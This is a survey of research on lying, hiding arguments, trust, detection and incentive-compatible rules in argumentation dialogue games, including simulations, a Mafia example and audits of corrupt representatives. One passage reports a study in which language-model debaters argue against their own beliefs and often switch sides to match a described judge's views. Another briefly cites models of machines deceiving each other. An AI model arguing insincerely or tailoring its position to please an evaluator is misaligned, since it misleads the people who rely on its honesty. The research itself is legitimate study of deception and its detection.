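Alice proposes the laboratory and Bob answers with Strict. Her only reply is Grade, which she knows to be wrong because of Failures. If she is honest, she passes and loses. If she plays Grade, Bob can defeat it honestly with Failures. But he may play Assistant instead, although he knows about Leave. Alice then accuses him of hiding Leave, and she wins because he has no excuse. In that case her dishonest argument helps her by giving Bob an opportunity to be dishonest, which he takes despite having a better reply.

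The example also shows why accusing is often better than asserting. If Alice only asserted Leave, Bob could go back to Grade, attack it with Failures and still win. If she accuses him instead, he must answer Leave at once, and Failures doesn't attack Leave.

Such wins were rare when the players could pass freely. In one of the two cases, the dishonest persuader exposed the listener in 22 dialogues (2.0 per cent) and lost all the others. In the other case, the persuader exposed the listener in 2 dialogues (7.4 per cent). Under other rules on passing, the share ranged from zero to 33.3 per cent, but the highest figure is 2 of about 6 dialogues.

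### Two conclusions that conflict

Kokusho and Takahashi conclude that dishonest arguments affect a player's chances of persuading an opponent or winning a debate game. But they write that their simulations showed no significant effect of dishonesty or of passing. They report no statistical test.

The table is evidence that dishonesty helps slightly in persuasion. The honest and dishonest persuaders started from the same trees and the same knowledge, so differences in what they knew don't explain the three extra cases. But with only five trees, these cases are little evidence about other disputes. For debate games, Kokusho and Takahashi give no results for an honest persuader, so there is nothing to compare the dishonest one with.

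Dominance is also a coarse measure. In one of the two special cases, a persuader's share of wins rises from zero to 2 per cent, but she is not dominant before or after. Comparing the shares directly would show the change.

### The larger simulation

Later in 2018, Kokusho and Takahashi made that comparison in *Evaluation of a Dialogue Model for Untrusted Arguments*. They used 50 trees of at most 15 arguments, with five sets of starting knowledge per tree, giving 250 cases for each combination. For each case, they calculated the share of dialogues the persuader won when she could be dishonest and the share she won when every argument after her opening claim had to be honest. The listener could be dishonest in both conditions.

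| Who knows the whole tree | Who has a model of the other | Dishonesty raises her share | No difference | Dishonesty lowers her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | Persuader | 89 cases | 153 | 8 |
| Persuader | Listener | 61 cases | 149 | 40 |
| Listener | Persuader | 1 case | 217 | 32 |
| Listener | Listener | 24 cases | 210 | 16 |

Dishonesty made no difference in nearly three quarters of the cases. It helped most when the persuader knew the whole tree and the listener had no model of her. Kokusho and Takahashi say this was because she had more replies available and because her dishonest arguments led him to make more dishonest arguments himself, which she could expose. When the listener had a model of her, he could expose her dishonesty too, and it lowered her share in 40 cases, compared with 8 when he had no model.

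These results agree with the smaller simulation, where the persuader knew the whole tree in all three extra cases. They don't contradict Sakama's result about better-informed players, because the persuader here may have to defend an opening claim that her own framework rejects.

The table gives the direction of each change but not its size. A case counts as a gain whether the persuader's share rises by one percentage point or by fifty.

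This time, Kokusho and Takahashi also tested whether a model of the listener helps a dishonest persuader, keeping everything else the same. Compared with having no model, a complete model raised the persuader's share in 29 cases and lowered it in 2. A model with a quarter of the arguments raised it in 7 and lowered it in 16. A complete model therefore helps occasionally, while a partial one may be slightly worse than having none.

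### Avoiding repetition

The persuader sometimes lost because she repeated an argument. She used it to accuse the listener or to excuse herself, then asserted it later. If he had answered it by then, he could accuse her of hiding his answer, as Bob did with Charlie's retirement.

Kokusho and Takahashi therefore tried a strategy in which the persuader may be dishonest but never asserts an argument she has already used in an accusation or an excuse. When the listener knew the whole tree and only the persuader had a model, this strategy did better than honesty in 30 cases and worse in 2. Without this restriction, dishonesty had done better in 1 case and worse in 32.

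Only the dishonest persuader in this comparison was banned from repeating herself, so some or all of the improvement may come from avoiding repetition rather than from dishonesty. Testing an honest persuader under the same ban would separate the two effects.

Kokusho and Takahashi also tested a version of Yokohama and Takahashi's cautious strategy, in which the persuader stops once the listener seems to agree. When she knew the whole tree and had a model of the listener, her share was lower in 97 cases than when she could choose any legal move, and it was never higher. Kokusho and Takahashi attribute the lower shares to her failure to accuse him when she could.

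### Counting dialogues and skilled play

Both simulations give equal weight to every dialogue, including those in which a player overlooks an obvious winning reply. In the laboratory example, Alice's dishonesty helps her only if Bob makes the mistake of choosing Assistant over Failures, but her results still improve when all dialogues are counted.

The count can also make dishonesty look harmful when it isn't. A skilled persuader can ignore any dishonest reply that would lose, so extra replies cannot worsen her best result. In these simulations, however, each losing reply adds lost dialogues and lowers her share of wins, which may explain some of the cases in which dishonesty lowered it.

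A better test would count the cases in which the persuader can force a win, first with honest arguments only and then with all her arguments. A program could do this on trees this small by working backwards from the end of each dialogue. Real players couldn't, because they cannot see each other's frameworks, but the comparison would separate the value of a dishonest argument from the effect of the opponent's mistakes. Kokusho and Takahashi named the strategic choice of moves as the next thing to study.

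The trees also leave out much of what makes dishonesty hard to judge. No two arguments in a tree attack each other, and every argument ends up in or out, never undecided. So the simulations include no player who backs one of two equally good guesses, as in Sakama's incredible claims, and the ban on excuses that form a loop never applies. The players' starting models never contain an argument the other player does not know, which rules out the most damaging kind of false accusation.

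### Debating against one's own beliefs

Researchers have done little to extend these simulations. Kwansei Gakuin University's *List of Publications (Since 2000)*, which covers Takahashi's work up to March 2026, has no later paper on dishonest dialogue. *Argumentation-based Dialogue Games for Modelling Deception* (Sarkadi, 2020) presents three models of how machines might deceive each other in argument, so that designers can learn to counter them, but the models don't measure how often deception succeeds.

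Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested something similar with language models in place of argument trees. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then dropped every question on which any model changed its answer after a rewording, which left 145. The models debated these questions in pairs, with three turns each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

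In the main comparison, each model argued both sides of every question. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This suggests that dishonesty was a disadvantage, but the judge's own opinions may explain the result. When the debaters argued simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question in 84.5 per cent of its decisions, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the judge shared most of the debaters' beliefs, a model that argued sincerely would usually have been defending what the judge already believed.

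A separate comparison of single arguments gave a similar result. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had made for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may lead to more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people, but they are unsure whether this explanation applies to language models.

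They also ran debates in which the second speaker saw the first one's argument before replying and so had the last word. The judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Having the last word was an advantage even though, unlike in a formal debate game, no rule gave the win to the last speaker.

Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side and described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own. The models often switched to the described judge's side. But the judge who decided the debates was told to be objective and did not hold those views, so the experiment cannot show whether switching would have helped the models win.

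## Judging players by trust and behaviour

Detection becomes harder when there are more than two players. If two speakers accuse each other of lying, a third player may have to choose between them without knowing which is right. He may then rely on how they argued before. Arisaka and colleagues study this situation in their Mafia example, which has a killer, a detective and a civilian. If the killer and the detective vote against each other, the civilian's vote decides the game.

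### Who knows and says what in Mafia

The detective knows everyone's role, while the civilian knows only his own. The killer knows that neither of the others is the killer, but he does not know whether one of them is a detective. They make these announcements:

| Turn | Player | Announcement | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian | The detective is the killer (a guess). | nothing |
| 2 | Detective | I am the detective, and he is the killer. | Her claim about her role attacks the civilian's guess. |
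| 3 | Killer | I am the detective, and she is the killer. | His accusation attacks both of her claims. |
| 4 | Detective | He is the killer (repeated). | Her accusation attacks both of his claims. |

Each player adds these arguments to a private framework. The killer's framework also contains his secret, the argument that he is the killer. The secret and his accusation attack each other, and the secret also attacks his claim to be the detective. The detective knows the secret and knows that he knows it. The civilian has never heard it from anyone he is sure knows it.

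### Putting facts first

To deal with false arguments and false attacks, each player separates known facts from other arguments. If one of those other arguments attacks a fact, the player reverses the attack. If the two attack each other, the player keeps only the fact's attack.

Without this step, even the killer could defend two positions after turn 4. In one, he is the killer and she is the detective. In the other, the roles are swapped, which contradicts what he knows about himself. When he puts facts first, his secret defeats both of his false claims, and only the first position is left.

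The step changes the detective's framework but not the civilian's:

| Attack after turn 4 | In the detective's framework | In the civilian's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The killer's accusation attacks her claim to be the detective. | She reverses it. | He leaves it as it is. |
| The two accusations attack each other. | She keeps only her own accusation's attack. | He keeps both attacks. |
| The killer's accusation and his secret attack each other. | She keeps only the secret's attack. | He does not know the secret. |

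A liar can no longer fake a change of mind by announcing a false attack on an argument that the listener knows is a fact.

### How the detective catches the killer

The detective can check the killer's claims as soon as he makes them in turn 3. She uses a model of what the speaker knows, as the listener does in Takahashi and Yokohama's two-player dialogues.

1. She labels the arguments that the players have announced. Nothing announced so far attacks the killer's two claims, so both are in.
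2. She labels the arguments in her model of the killer's framework, which also contains his secret. She treats the secret as a fact, so it is in and both of his claims are out.
3. She compares the labels of the two claims he has just made. He defends both in public, but in her model he accepts neither.
4. She concludes that he is dishonest.

She must label all the arguments before narrowing the comparison to his two new claims. If she started with only those two, she would leave out the secret, and nothing would count against them.

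A framework may allow several positions, so Arisaka and colleagues define the verdicts by comparing sets of positions. The verdict is "dishonest" if no position the speaker could publicly defend on the new arguments matches one he could privately hold. It is "honest" if the two sets are the same and the listener knows that every new argument is a fact known to the speaker. Otherwise the verdict is "?".

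The table applies these definitions to the game and to two other moves the players could make after turn 2. It assumes that players attribute to each other only announced arguments and facts they are sure the other knows.

| Announcement | Judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The killer claims to be the detective and accuses her. | Detective | dishonest |
| The killer claims to be the detective and accuses her. | Civilian | ? |
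| The detective reveals her role and accuses the killer. | Civilian | ? |
| The detective reveals her role and accuses the killer. | Killer | ? |
| The killer confesses. | Detective | honest |
| The killer confesses. | Civilian | ? |
| The civilian accuses the killer instead of the detective. | Detective | ? |

The civilian can't include the killer's secret in his model of the killer, so he reaches the same verdict on the lie as on the truth. The killer knows that the detective's accusation is true, but can't tell whether the accuser is the detective or a civilian who guessed correctly. The last row avoids the false alarm that the odd-path rule raises when a player changes his guess.

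The killer can also avoid being judged dishonest by being vague. He can suggest that the detective may be bluffing about her role, instead of claiming the role himself. He doesn't know whether there is a detective, so this suggestion contradicts nothing he knows. Arisaka and colleagues note that this protects his reputation, which may make it the better tactic if the same people play again.

### How trust settles a conflict

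In this model, each player rates every other player's trustworthiness with a whole number. A verdict of "dishonest" lowers the rating or leaves it unchanged, "honest" raises it or leaves it unchanged, and "?" never changes it. Arisaka and colleagues do not specify how large the changes should be.

A listener uses trust ratings when two other players' arguments attack each other and he knows neither to be a fact. He then keeps only the attack from the player he trusts more.

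After turn 4, the civilian faces two accusations that attack each other. If he trusts the detective more, he accepts her accusation and votes against the killer. If he trusts the killer more, he accepts that the detective is the killer and votes against her, so his own team may lose. If he trusts them equally, he can accept either accusation and has to pick one.

The detective's check therefore doesn't help her persuade the civilian. It may lower her own rating of the killer, but it doesn't change the civilian's. He can use only what he learned about the two players earlier, for example by catching one of them lying in a game where he was the detective. In Mafia this is a poor guide, because a player who lied as the killer may have a different role in the next game.

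Arisaka and colleagues keep trust out of the honesty check because they regard it as a subjective bias. If listeners used trust to judge honesty, a player could seem dishonest because of a bad reputation and then lose even more trust.

### Updating trust after each round

Ogunniye, Toniolo and Oren deliberately include such a feedback loop in *A Dynamic Model of Trust in Dialogues*. They compare it to a courtroom, where people stop believing a witness who repeatedly seems to lie, even if the witness is honest later.

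Their dialogue consists of rounds, each about one claim. Players can assert the claim, contradict an argument, retract one of their own, or leave the round. Everyone can see which arguments each player stands by. At the end of a round, each player ranks the others using three rules:

- **Self-contradiction:** trust a player less if his arguments conflict with each other.
- **Lack of justification:** trust a player less if he cannot defend an argument against someone else's.
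- **Retraction:** trust a player less if he withdraws an argument after someone attacks it.

Each player ranks the faults by importance and can change this order between rounds. Under the resulting trust ranking, if a less trusted player's argument attacks a more trusted player's, the attack is reversed.

In their example, three people discuss the death penalty. Call them Ian, Jo and Kim.

| Speaker | Argument | What it attacks |
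|---|---|---|
| Ian | The death penalty is a legitimate form of punishment. | nothing |
| Jo | God does not want us to kill. | Ian's claim |
| Kim | God does not exist. | Jo's argument |
| Ian | Some people believe in God. | Kim's argument that God does not exist |
| Kim | The law on the death penalty should not depend on some people's beliefs. | Jo's argument |

Kim then updates her ranking. She finds that Jo lacks justification, because nobody has answered Kim's last argument against Jo's. She also finds that Ian has contradicted himself, because his remark about believers defends Jo's argument against his own claim. Kim considers lack of justification the worse fault, so she ranks Ian above Jo. She trusts herself more than either.

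In her view, "God does not exist" and "Some people believe in God" attack each other. Because she trusts herself more than Ian, her argument wins. She accepts both of her own arguments, as well as Ian's claim that the death penalty is legitimate.

In the next round, Kim finds that Ian and Jo each lack justification for an argument. She now ranks Jo above Ian because Jo has another argument that nobody has defeated. None of the three rules includes this tie-break.

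The finding that Ian contradicted himself doesn't follow from the rules either. The formal definition of self-contradiction requires one of a player's arguments to attack another directly, but Ian's two arguments are three attacks apart, with Jo's and Kim's arguments between them. Kim would still rank him above Jo, so the mistake does not affect the result of this round.

Kim is also judging a discussion she takes part in. Jo loses trust because Kim considers one of her own arguments unanswered. Ogunniye and colleagues partly address this by giving the highest status to conclusions that every participant accepts under their own ranking. This limits one biased participant's effect on the group's conclusions, but Kim still trusts Jo less.

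### Lying and hiding in online debates

Kontarinis and Toni, in *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates* (2015), look for dishonest users without modelling what each user knows. They focus on online debates with many users, where nobody can see another user's private beliefs. Like Brännström and colleagues in their later work on manipulation, they use frameworks in which arguments can support as well as attack each other.

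Each debate is about one argument, called the issue, which has a strength between 0 and 1. Supports raise this strength and attacks lower it. Some users want the strength as high as possible, and others as low as possible. On each turn, a user adds an attack or a support, or passes.

A user lies if he adds an attack or support that is not in his own private framework. He hides if he passes when he could have changed the issue's strength by adding an attack or support from that framework. Hiding differs from withholding because a user who hides makes no argument on that turn.

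For example, suppose the issue is whether to address global warming now. A user opposes acting now but knows that recent studies show real effects. If he passes instead of mentioning the studies, he is hiding. If someone else mentions them and he replies with an objection he does not believe, he is lying.

### Three measures of behaviour

Kontarinis and Toni compute three attributes for each user, all between 0 and 1.

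**Activity** is the share of a user's turns on which he does not pass. A user who makes two additions and passes three times scores 2/5, or 0.4.

**Opinionatedness** measures how consistently a user pushes the issue's strength in one direction. It is the size of his net effect divided by the sum of the sizes of his individual effects. If he raises the strength from 0.2 to 0.7 and later lowers it from 0.5 to 0, his score is |0.5 − 0.5| / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0. A user whose moves all push the same way scores 1.

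**Classifiability** measures how closely a user matches the nearest of several known groups, such as people who consider global warming a threat. Each group has a typical framework. A user disagrees with the framework when he adds an attack or support that it does not contain, or when it contains one that nobody in the debate has added. The score is the number of agreements divided by the number of agreements and disagreements combined.

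Suppose a group's framework contains two attacks and one support. The user has added one of the attacks, someone else has added the support, and nobody has added the other attack. The user then has two agreements and one disagreement, so he scores 2/3 for that group.

They tested two hypotheses:

1. A user with above-average activity, above-average opinionatedness and below-average classifiability lies more than average. Liars can make up extra moves, choose them to help their side, and so depart from what their group usually says.
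2. A user with below-average activity and above-average opinionatedness hides more than average. Hiders pass when the only things they could truthfully add would hurt their side.

### Testing the measures in simulated debates

Kontarinis and Toni knew of no collection of real debates that recorded who had been dishonest, so they simulated 100,000 debates with 12 users each. For each debate, they randomly generated three groups, each with a framework of at most 20 arguments. They created four users from each group by copying each attack or support in its framework with a probability of 90 per cent. In each group, one user was always honest, one could lie, one could hide, and one could do both.

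Users took turns choosing the move that helped their side most. If every available move would hurt their side, users who could hide passed, while the others had to make a truthful move if they had one. The liars chose their lies from a randomly generated stock. A debate ended after 12 passes in a row.

The program then checked each hypothesis for all 1.2 million users:

| Prediction | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Correctly cleared | Missed |
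|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies more than average | 163,408 | 73,829 | 726,681 | 236,082 |
| Hides more than average | 211,514 | 193,378 | 613,497 | 181,611 |

Kontarinis and Toni consider these results preliminary but supportive. About 69 per cent of users flagged for lying lied more than average, compared with 33 per cent of all users. But the test missed 59 per cent of above-average liars. For hiding, only 52 per cent of the flags were correct, and the test missed 46 per cent of above-average hiders.

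The tests for lying and hiding correctly classified 74.2 and 68.8 per cent of users, respectively. A judge who never flagged anyone would have correctly classified 66.7 and 67.2 per cent. The test for lying is therefore somewhat useful, while the test for hiding barely improves on flagging nobody, at least by this measure.

Someone who lied a little less than average also counts as "wrongly flagged", so the figures don't show how many completely honest users the tests flagged.

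The simulation also favours the hypotheses. Its honest users have to make points against their own side when they have nothing better to say, so they tend to be less opinionated than hiders. In a real debate, an honest person may never volunteer points for the other side, which would make him as opinionated as a hider.

### Mistaken and unusual players

The three methods require different information:

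| Method | Evidence from the dialogue | Other information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arisaka and colleagues | Announced arguments and attacks | Facts that the speaker knows, and ratings from earlier dialogues |
| Ogunniye and colleagues | Arguments, attacks and retractions | The judge's current ranking of the players and order of the three faults |
| Kontarinis and Toni | Every user's moves and passes, and their effects on the issue's strength | The typical framework of each group |

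The first method can treat a mistaken speaker fairly, because the listener compares the speaker's claims with what the speaker knows, not with the truth. The civilian's first accusation is wrong, but the detective does not find him dishonest. The method could fail if the listener is wrong about what the speaker knows. Arisaka and colleagues rule this out by definition, because a player can treat something as a fact known to another player only if that player really knows it.

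In a real game, a detective might misread a card and take the civilian for the killer. If he then truthfully said he was a civilian, she would judge him dishonest. He could not change her mind by argument, because she would treat her mistake as a fact and reverse any attack on it.

Under the rules of Ogunniye and colleagues, a player can lose trust for correcting an honest mistake. They note that a judge may be more lenient with a player who retracts an argument because he has learned something than with one who has run out of replies. But both players make the same move, so the judge has to guess the reason. In Mafia, the civilian could lose trust for withdrawing his wrong guess, and the killer could avoid that loss by sticking to his lie.

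The method of Kontarinis and Toni is most likely to misjudge people with unusual opinions. Someone who sincerely holds a rare view, talks a lot and always argues for the same side fits their description of a liar. They acknowledge that low classifiability may reflect honest disagreement. But their simulation cannot show how often the method wrongly flags such people, because every honest user's framework is a copy of a group's framework with some parts missing, so no honest user has an argument that his group lacks.

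A quiet user may also be flagged for hiding even if he had nothing more to say. If he makes one honest point that changes the issue's strength and then passes, his activity is low and his opinionatedness is 1, because a single move can push in only one direction.

Another problem is that users can learn during a debate, but the private frameworks in this method never change, as Arisaka and colleagues point out. If a new argument convinces someone and he adds a point of his own that builds on it, he is by definition lying, because the point was not in his original framework, even though he believes it.

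Kontarinis and Toni suggest that users and administrators treat the results as "red flags", and do not claim to identify liars and hiders definitively. An administrator could use a flag to decide whom to question, and that user could then explain an unusual argument or a long silence.

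## Rules and audits that discourage dishonesty

The designer of a debate game can write rules under which players gain nothing from dishonesty, instead of relying on an administrator to act on red flags and catch dishonest people one at a time. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players behave as the designer wants. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applied it to Dung's argumentation frameworks.

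### Submitting every argument at once

In one game, each player has a set of arguments he can make, and all players submit arguments to a judge at the same time. The judge combines the submissions, computes the grounded labelling and accepts the arguments labelled "in". The game is strategy-proof if submitting all his arguments is at least as good for each player as any other choice, whatever the others submit. A player in a strategy-proof game does not need an opponent model, because no prediction about the others could give him a reason to hide an argument.

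Rahwan and Larson rule out invented arguments by assuming an outside verifier who can check whether a player could really make an argument and expels anyone caught inventing one. They compare this to a court that disregards all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury. Players can still hide arguments, and Rahwan and Larson consider this almost impossible to detect in practice. For example, a witness may hide evidence against the defendant because it also damages the witness's own character.

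Here, a truthful player submits everything he could argue, whether or not he believes it. In the trial, a truthful prosecutor could submit his argument that a light was shining, as long as he also submitted the fact that the light was broken. The judge would then reject the argument about the light.

### When hiding an argument pays

Whether a player gains by hiding an argument depends on what he wants. Rahwan and Larson study players who want the judge to accept as many of their arguments as possible, like politicians who lose face whenever an argument fails. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé study players who each care about a single argument, called the player's focal argument.

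Their main example has the same graph as the ferry dispute. In that dispute, A (the cover date shows that the timetable is this year's) attacks B (nothing shows that the timetable is this year's), B attacks C (there is no ferry today), and C attacks D (we should take the ferry).

Suppose a traveller holds arguments A and D and wants the judge to accept D. One companion holds only B and another holds only C, and each wants the judge to accept their own argument. The last two rows of the table add E, which attacks C. E is the traveller's argument that the company has announced an extra ferry.

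| Arguments submitted | In | Out | Result for the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A, C | B, D | loses |
| B, C, D | B, D | C | wins |
| A, B, C, D, E | A, D, E | B, C | wins |
| B, C, D, E | B, D, E | C | wins |

Without E, the traveller wins by hiding A, because A defeats B, the argument that would have protected his proposal. Adding E means he gains nothing by hiding A, since nothing attacks E, so C is out and D is in whatever his companions submit. This works only if he holds E himself. If E belonged to a companion who might not submit it, he would do better to hide A in case he needed B.

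### Conditions for honest submission

Rahwan and colleagues prove exactly when the game is strategy-proof for players who can hide arguments but not invent them. The condition is that if the judge does not accept any given player's focal argument when that player submits everything, hiding any arguments must not get it accepted, whatever the other players submit. This is little more than the definition of strategy-proofness restated for players with focal arguments, and Rahwan and colleagues admit that it is difficult to apply.

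They therefore give a simpler condition that is sufficient: no path with an odd number of attacks leads from any of a player's arguments to his focal argument. The path may run through anyone's arguments. The proof adds a player's arguments one at a time:

1. Suppose the focal argument is in when the player submits only some of his arguments.
2. He adds another one. It can dislodge the focal argument only by attacking it or by attacking something that defends it, directly or through other arguments.
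3. Any such attack would lie on an odd path, and there are none, so the focal argument stays in.
4. He can repeat this until he has submitted everything.

The odd-path rule described earlier uses such paths to find players who have contradicted themselves, but here a designer uses them to find players who might have a reason to hide something. The ferry game fails the condition because the traveller's A is three attacks away from D. It still fails when he holds E, although he then has no reason to hide A, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

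Rahwan and Larson claim that, when players want as many arguments accepted as possible, the game is strategy-proof if and only if no odd path connects two arguments of the same player. Their proof that this condition is necessary uses only one graph, and the extra ferry example shows that it is not necessary in general. If the traveller submits A, D and E, the judge accepts all three whatever his companions do. Each companion has only one argument and cannot gain by hiding it. Submitting everything is therefore best for all of them, despite the odd path from A to D.

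Without a verifier, players can also submit arguments they do not have. The exact condition then compares a full, truthful submission with every possible set of arguments in the framework. Rahwan and colleagues again give a sufficient version, which has two parts and must hold for every player:

- No odd path leads from any of his own arguments to his focal argument, so hiding an argument cannot help.
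- No path with an even number of attacks leads to his focal argument from an argument he does not have, so inventing an argument cannot help.

The requirement about even paths is very demanding. In the traveller example without E, the companion who holds B might say nothing. If the traveller then truthfully submits A and D, C is in and D is out. If he submits B and D instead, C is out and D is in, so he wins by saying that nothing shows the timetable is this year's, although he has seen the date on the cover.

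To remove this temptation, the designer would have to ensure that every player already holds every argument that could defend his focal argument. The framework would also have to include, in advance, every lie anyone might tell. Few games will meet these requirements when people can invent an answer to almost any objection, so a designer would usually need the verifier.

Even when the conditions fail, the judge's method can make a particular trick useless. In Sakama's trial, the grounded labelling leaves the motive argument undecided both when the prosecutor hides the broken light and when he reveals it, so he gains nothing by hiding it, even if nobody ever finds out.

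Each framework has only one grounded labelling, so a judge who uses it also doesn't have to choose between labellings. In *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, Pan, Larson and Rahwan consider a judge who instead accepts a preferred extension, which is an admissible set not contained in any larger admissible set. A framework may have several, so the judge must pick one. Pan and colleagues show that, in general, no unbiased way of picking is strategy-proof.

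### Paying players when a proposal fails

A designer who cannot control which arguments attack which may be able to change what players earn. Fan and Toni (2016), in *On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues*, use this approach for two players who must coordinate but know only their own preferences. In their example, a husband buys meat or fish for a dinner party and his wife buys red or white wine. These are their payoffs:

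| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | Husband 2, wife 1 | Both 0 |
| Fish | Both 0 | Husband 1, wife 2 |

Suppose a couple discusses whether meat and red wine is the best combination for both of them. The proposal succeeds unless one of them discloses a preference for another combination. The wife prefers fish and white wine, but she might hide this to avoid ending up with nothing.

Fan and Toni therefore give both players an "honesty reward" if the proposal fails. Each player's reward equals his or her second-highest payoff, which is 1 for the wife. If she discloses her preference, the proposal fails and she receives 1. If she hides it, the proposal succeeds and she also receives 1, so she has no reason to hide it. The husband receives 2 if the proposal succeeds and 1 if it fails, so he has no reason to invent an objection.

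Fan and Toni prove that, with this reward, honesty is at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other player does. They also show that a smaller reward is not enough. If the wife received only 0.5 when the proposal failed, she would do better to hide her preference. The same comparison gives an upper limit, because a player whose reward exceeded his highest payoff would gain by sabotaging even his favourite proposal.

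The players can find every combination that neither would want to change alone by holding one dialogue for each of the four combinations. The reward in each dialogue is the player's second-highest payoff given the other's choice. Honesty is still a best strategy when the players add up their earnings. Honest players find two such combinations, meat with red wine and fish with white. They disclose only the preferences relevant to each proposal and never have to reveal their exact payoffs to each other.

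But whoever sets the rewards has to know those payoffs. Fan and Toni took the idea from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, where the price comes from another bidder. Here the reward depends on the player's own private payoff, and if the designer asked for it, the player could lie about that too.

### Private arguments and fixed aims

In many disputes, the parties reveal their arguments gradually. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, study the kind of game described earlier in which the whole exchange is judged after every move. Throughout the game, the proponent wants one critical argument accepted, and the opponent wants to prevent this. A player may add several private arguments in one move.

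In another version, the opponent has to establish the opposite conclusion, not just block the proponent's. The version where blocking is enough resembles a criminal trial, where the defence does not have to prove innocence.

Players have to be careful about what they disclose. In one example, investigators find a suspect's identity card near a murder scene, and he says that someone stole it. The prosecutor replies that only the suspect was near the scene. He answers that he was at facility A. But nobody can enter facility A without an identity card, so the prosecutor can now argue that his card was not stolen. She could not have made this argument until he said where he was.

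### Why choosing a move can be hard

On each turn, a player must find a set of private arguments that achieves their aim. With 20 private arguments, there are 1,048,576 possible sets, and each additional argument doubles that number. Checking one set is quick if the judge uses the grounded labelling, but the player may have to check many sets.

A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

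The proof in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete. In that problem, an agent's intentions together lead it to violate an obligation, and the task is to decide whether it can meet the obligation, without violating any others, by giving up some of those intentions. The proof translates each intention into a private rule, so choosing which intentions to keep becomes choosing which rules to play. A fast method for choosing moves would therefore also solve the problem about intentions quickly.

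Checking the possible moves is difficult because players can combine arguments. If they could add only one argument per turn, someone with 20 arguments would have at most 20 moves to check. Maher uses an example in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* to explain why he allows more. The opponent defeats two of the proponent's defences with a single argument. The proponent has a replacement for each defence but needs both at once, so she would lose if she could add only one per turn.

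### Representatives who lose on purpose

People often hire someone else to argue for them, and the representative's interests may differ from the client's. Governatori and colleagues consider two kinds of corruption: espionage, in which a player secretly learns the opponent's private arguments, and collusion, in which one player induces the other to lose. In the murder case, the suspect could collude by bribing the prosecutor not to claim that only the suspect was near the scene. The suspect would then never mention facility A, and his lie about the card would go undiscovered.

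A bribed representative can also lose by saying too much. The following example takes its moves from one of the paper's examples and adds a story about an insurance claim.

| Name | Argument | Player | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The insurer should pay, because a burst pipe flooded the kitchen. | Claimant | none |
| Wear | The policy does not cover this, because the pipe was old. | Insurer's lawyer | Claim |
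| Invoice | The pipe was new, because an invoice shows that a plumber replaced it last year. | Claimant | Wear |
| Address | The invoice proves nothing, because it gives a different address. | Insurer's lawyer | Invoice |
| Renumbering | The address proves nothing, because the council renumbered the street. | Insurer's lawyer | Address |

In normal play, the claimant makes the claim, the lawyer answers with Wear, the claimant produces Invoice, and the lawyer wins with Address. A bribed lawyer plays Renumbering together with Wear. When the claimant produces Invoice, Address can no longer defeat it, because Renumbering is already in the framework. The lawyer has no useful move left and loses.

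### What an auditor must see

An auditor needs a standard for judging play, and an obvious one is that a player may not stop while she can still make a move. The game record doesn't include the private arguments a player had left, so the auditor must learn them some other way to enforce this standard. The auditor would then catch a prosecutor who withheld her claim and conceded, but not the insurer's lawyer, who has no useful move left at the end.

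Maher therefore adds the standard that every move must be minimal, meaning that it achieves the player's aim and no smaller part of it would have done so. The bribed lawyer breaks this standard, because Wear alone would have defeated the claim. The auditor can determine this from the framework before the move and the arguments in the move, without seeing any other private arguments.

A fair standard must never force an honest player to make a worse move. Maher proves that requiring minimal moves, which contain no unnecessary arguments, meets this test, because a player can add an argument later if she needs it but can't take back one she has played. Requiring the fewest possible arguments would be unfair. In his example, a player can defeat two arguments with one reply or with two separate replies. Both moves are minimal, but she wins only with the two replies, because the opponent has a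 winning answer to the single reply.

Rahwan and Larson want players to tell the judge everything, whereas Maher's standard requires players to disclose no more than they need. A lawyer can pass Maher's audit while withholding a damaging fact or making an argument she doesn't believe. The audit protects the client from a disloyal representative, but it does little to protect the judge from dishonesty.

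### Whom the difficulty protects

Maher hopes that computational difficulty will discourage the corruption that audits miss. Voting researchers had already suggested that people may not manipulate an election if working out how is too hard. Colluders have to find a sequence of moves in which the intended player wins, every move achieves its player's aim, the loser's moves are minimal, and the loser has nothing left to play. Maher calls a game resistant to collusion if finding such a sequence is harder than playing honestly.

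The table gives his results for the grounded labelling. "coNP-complete" describes the task of confirming that an NP-complete search has no solution.

| Task | Arguments one must see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one honest move | The common framework and one's own arguments | NP-complete |
| Check that a move is minimal | The common framework and the move | coNP-complete |
| Check that the loser had no move left | The common framework and the loser's arguments | coNP-complete |
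| Plan a disguised collusion | Both players' arguments | Probably harder than honest play |
| Find a sure way to win by espionage | Both players' arguments | Probably harder still |

These comparisons are only probably true because they rest on widely believed but unproven assumptions. If a machine could instantly answer any NP-complete question, an honest player could use it to play the whole game quickly, but colluders using it would still face a long search in the worst cases.

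In theory, then, colluders face a harder computational problem than auditors. Auditing short moves is also easier than "coNP-complete" suggests, because a move with five arguments has only 31 smaller subsets to check, however many arguments the players hold.

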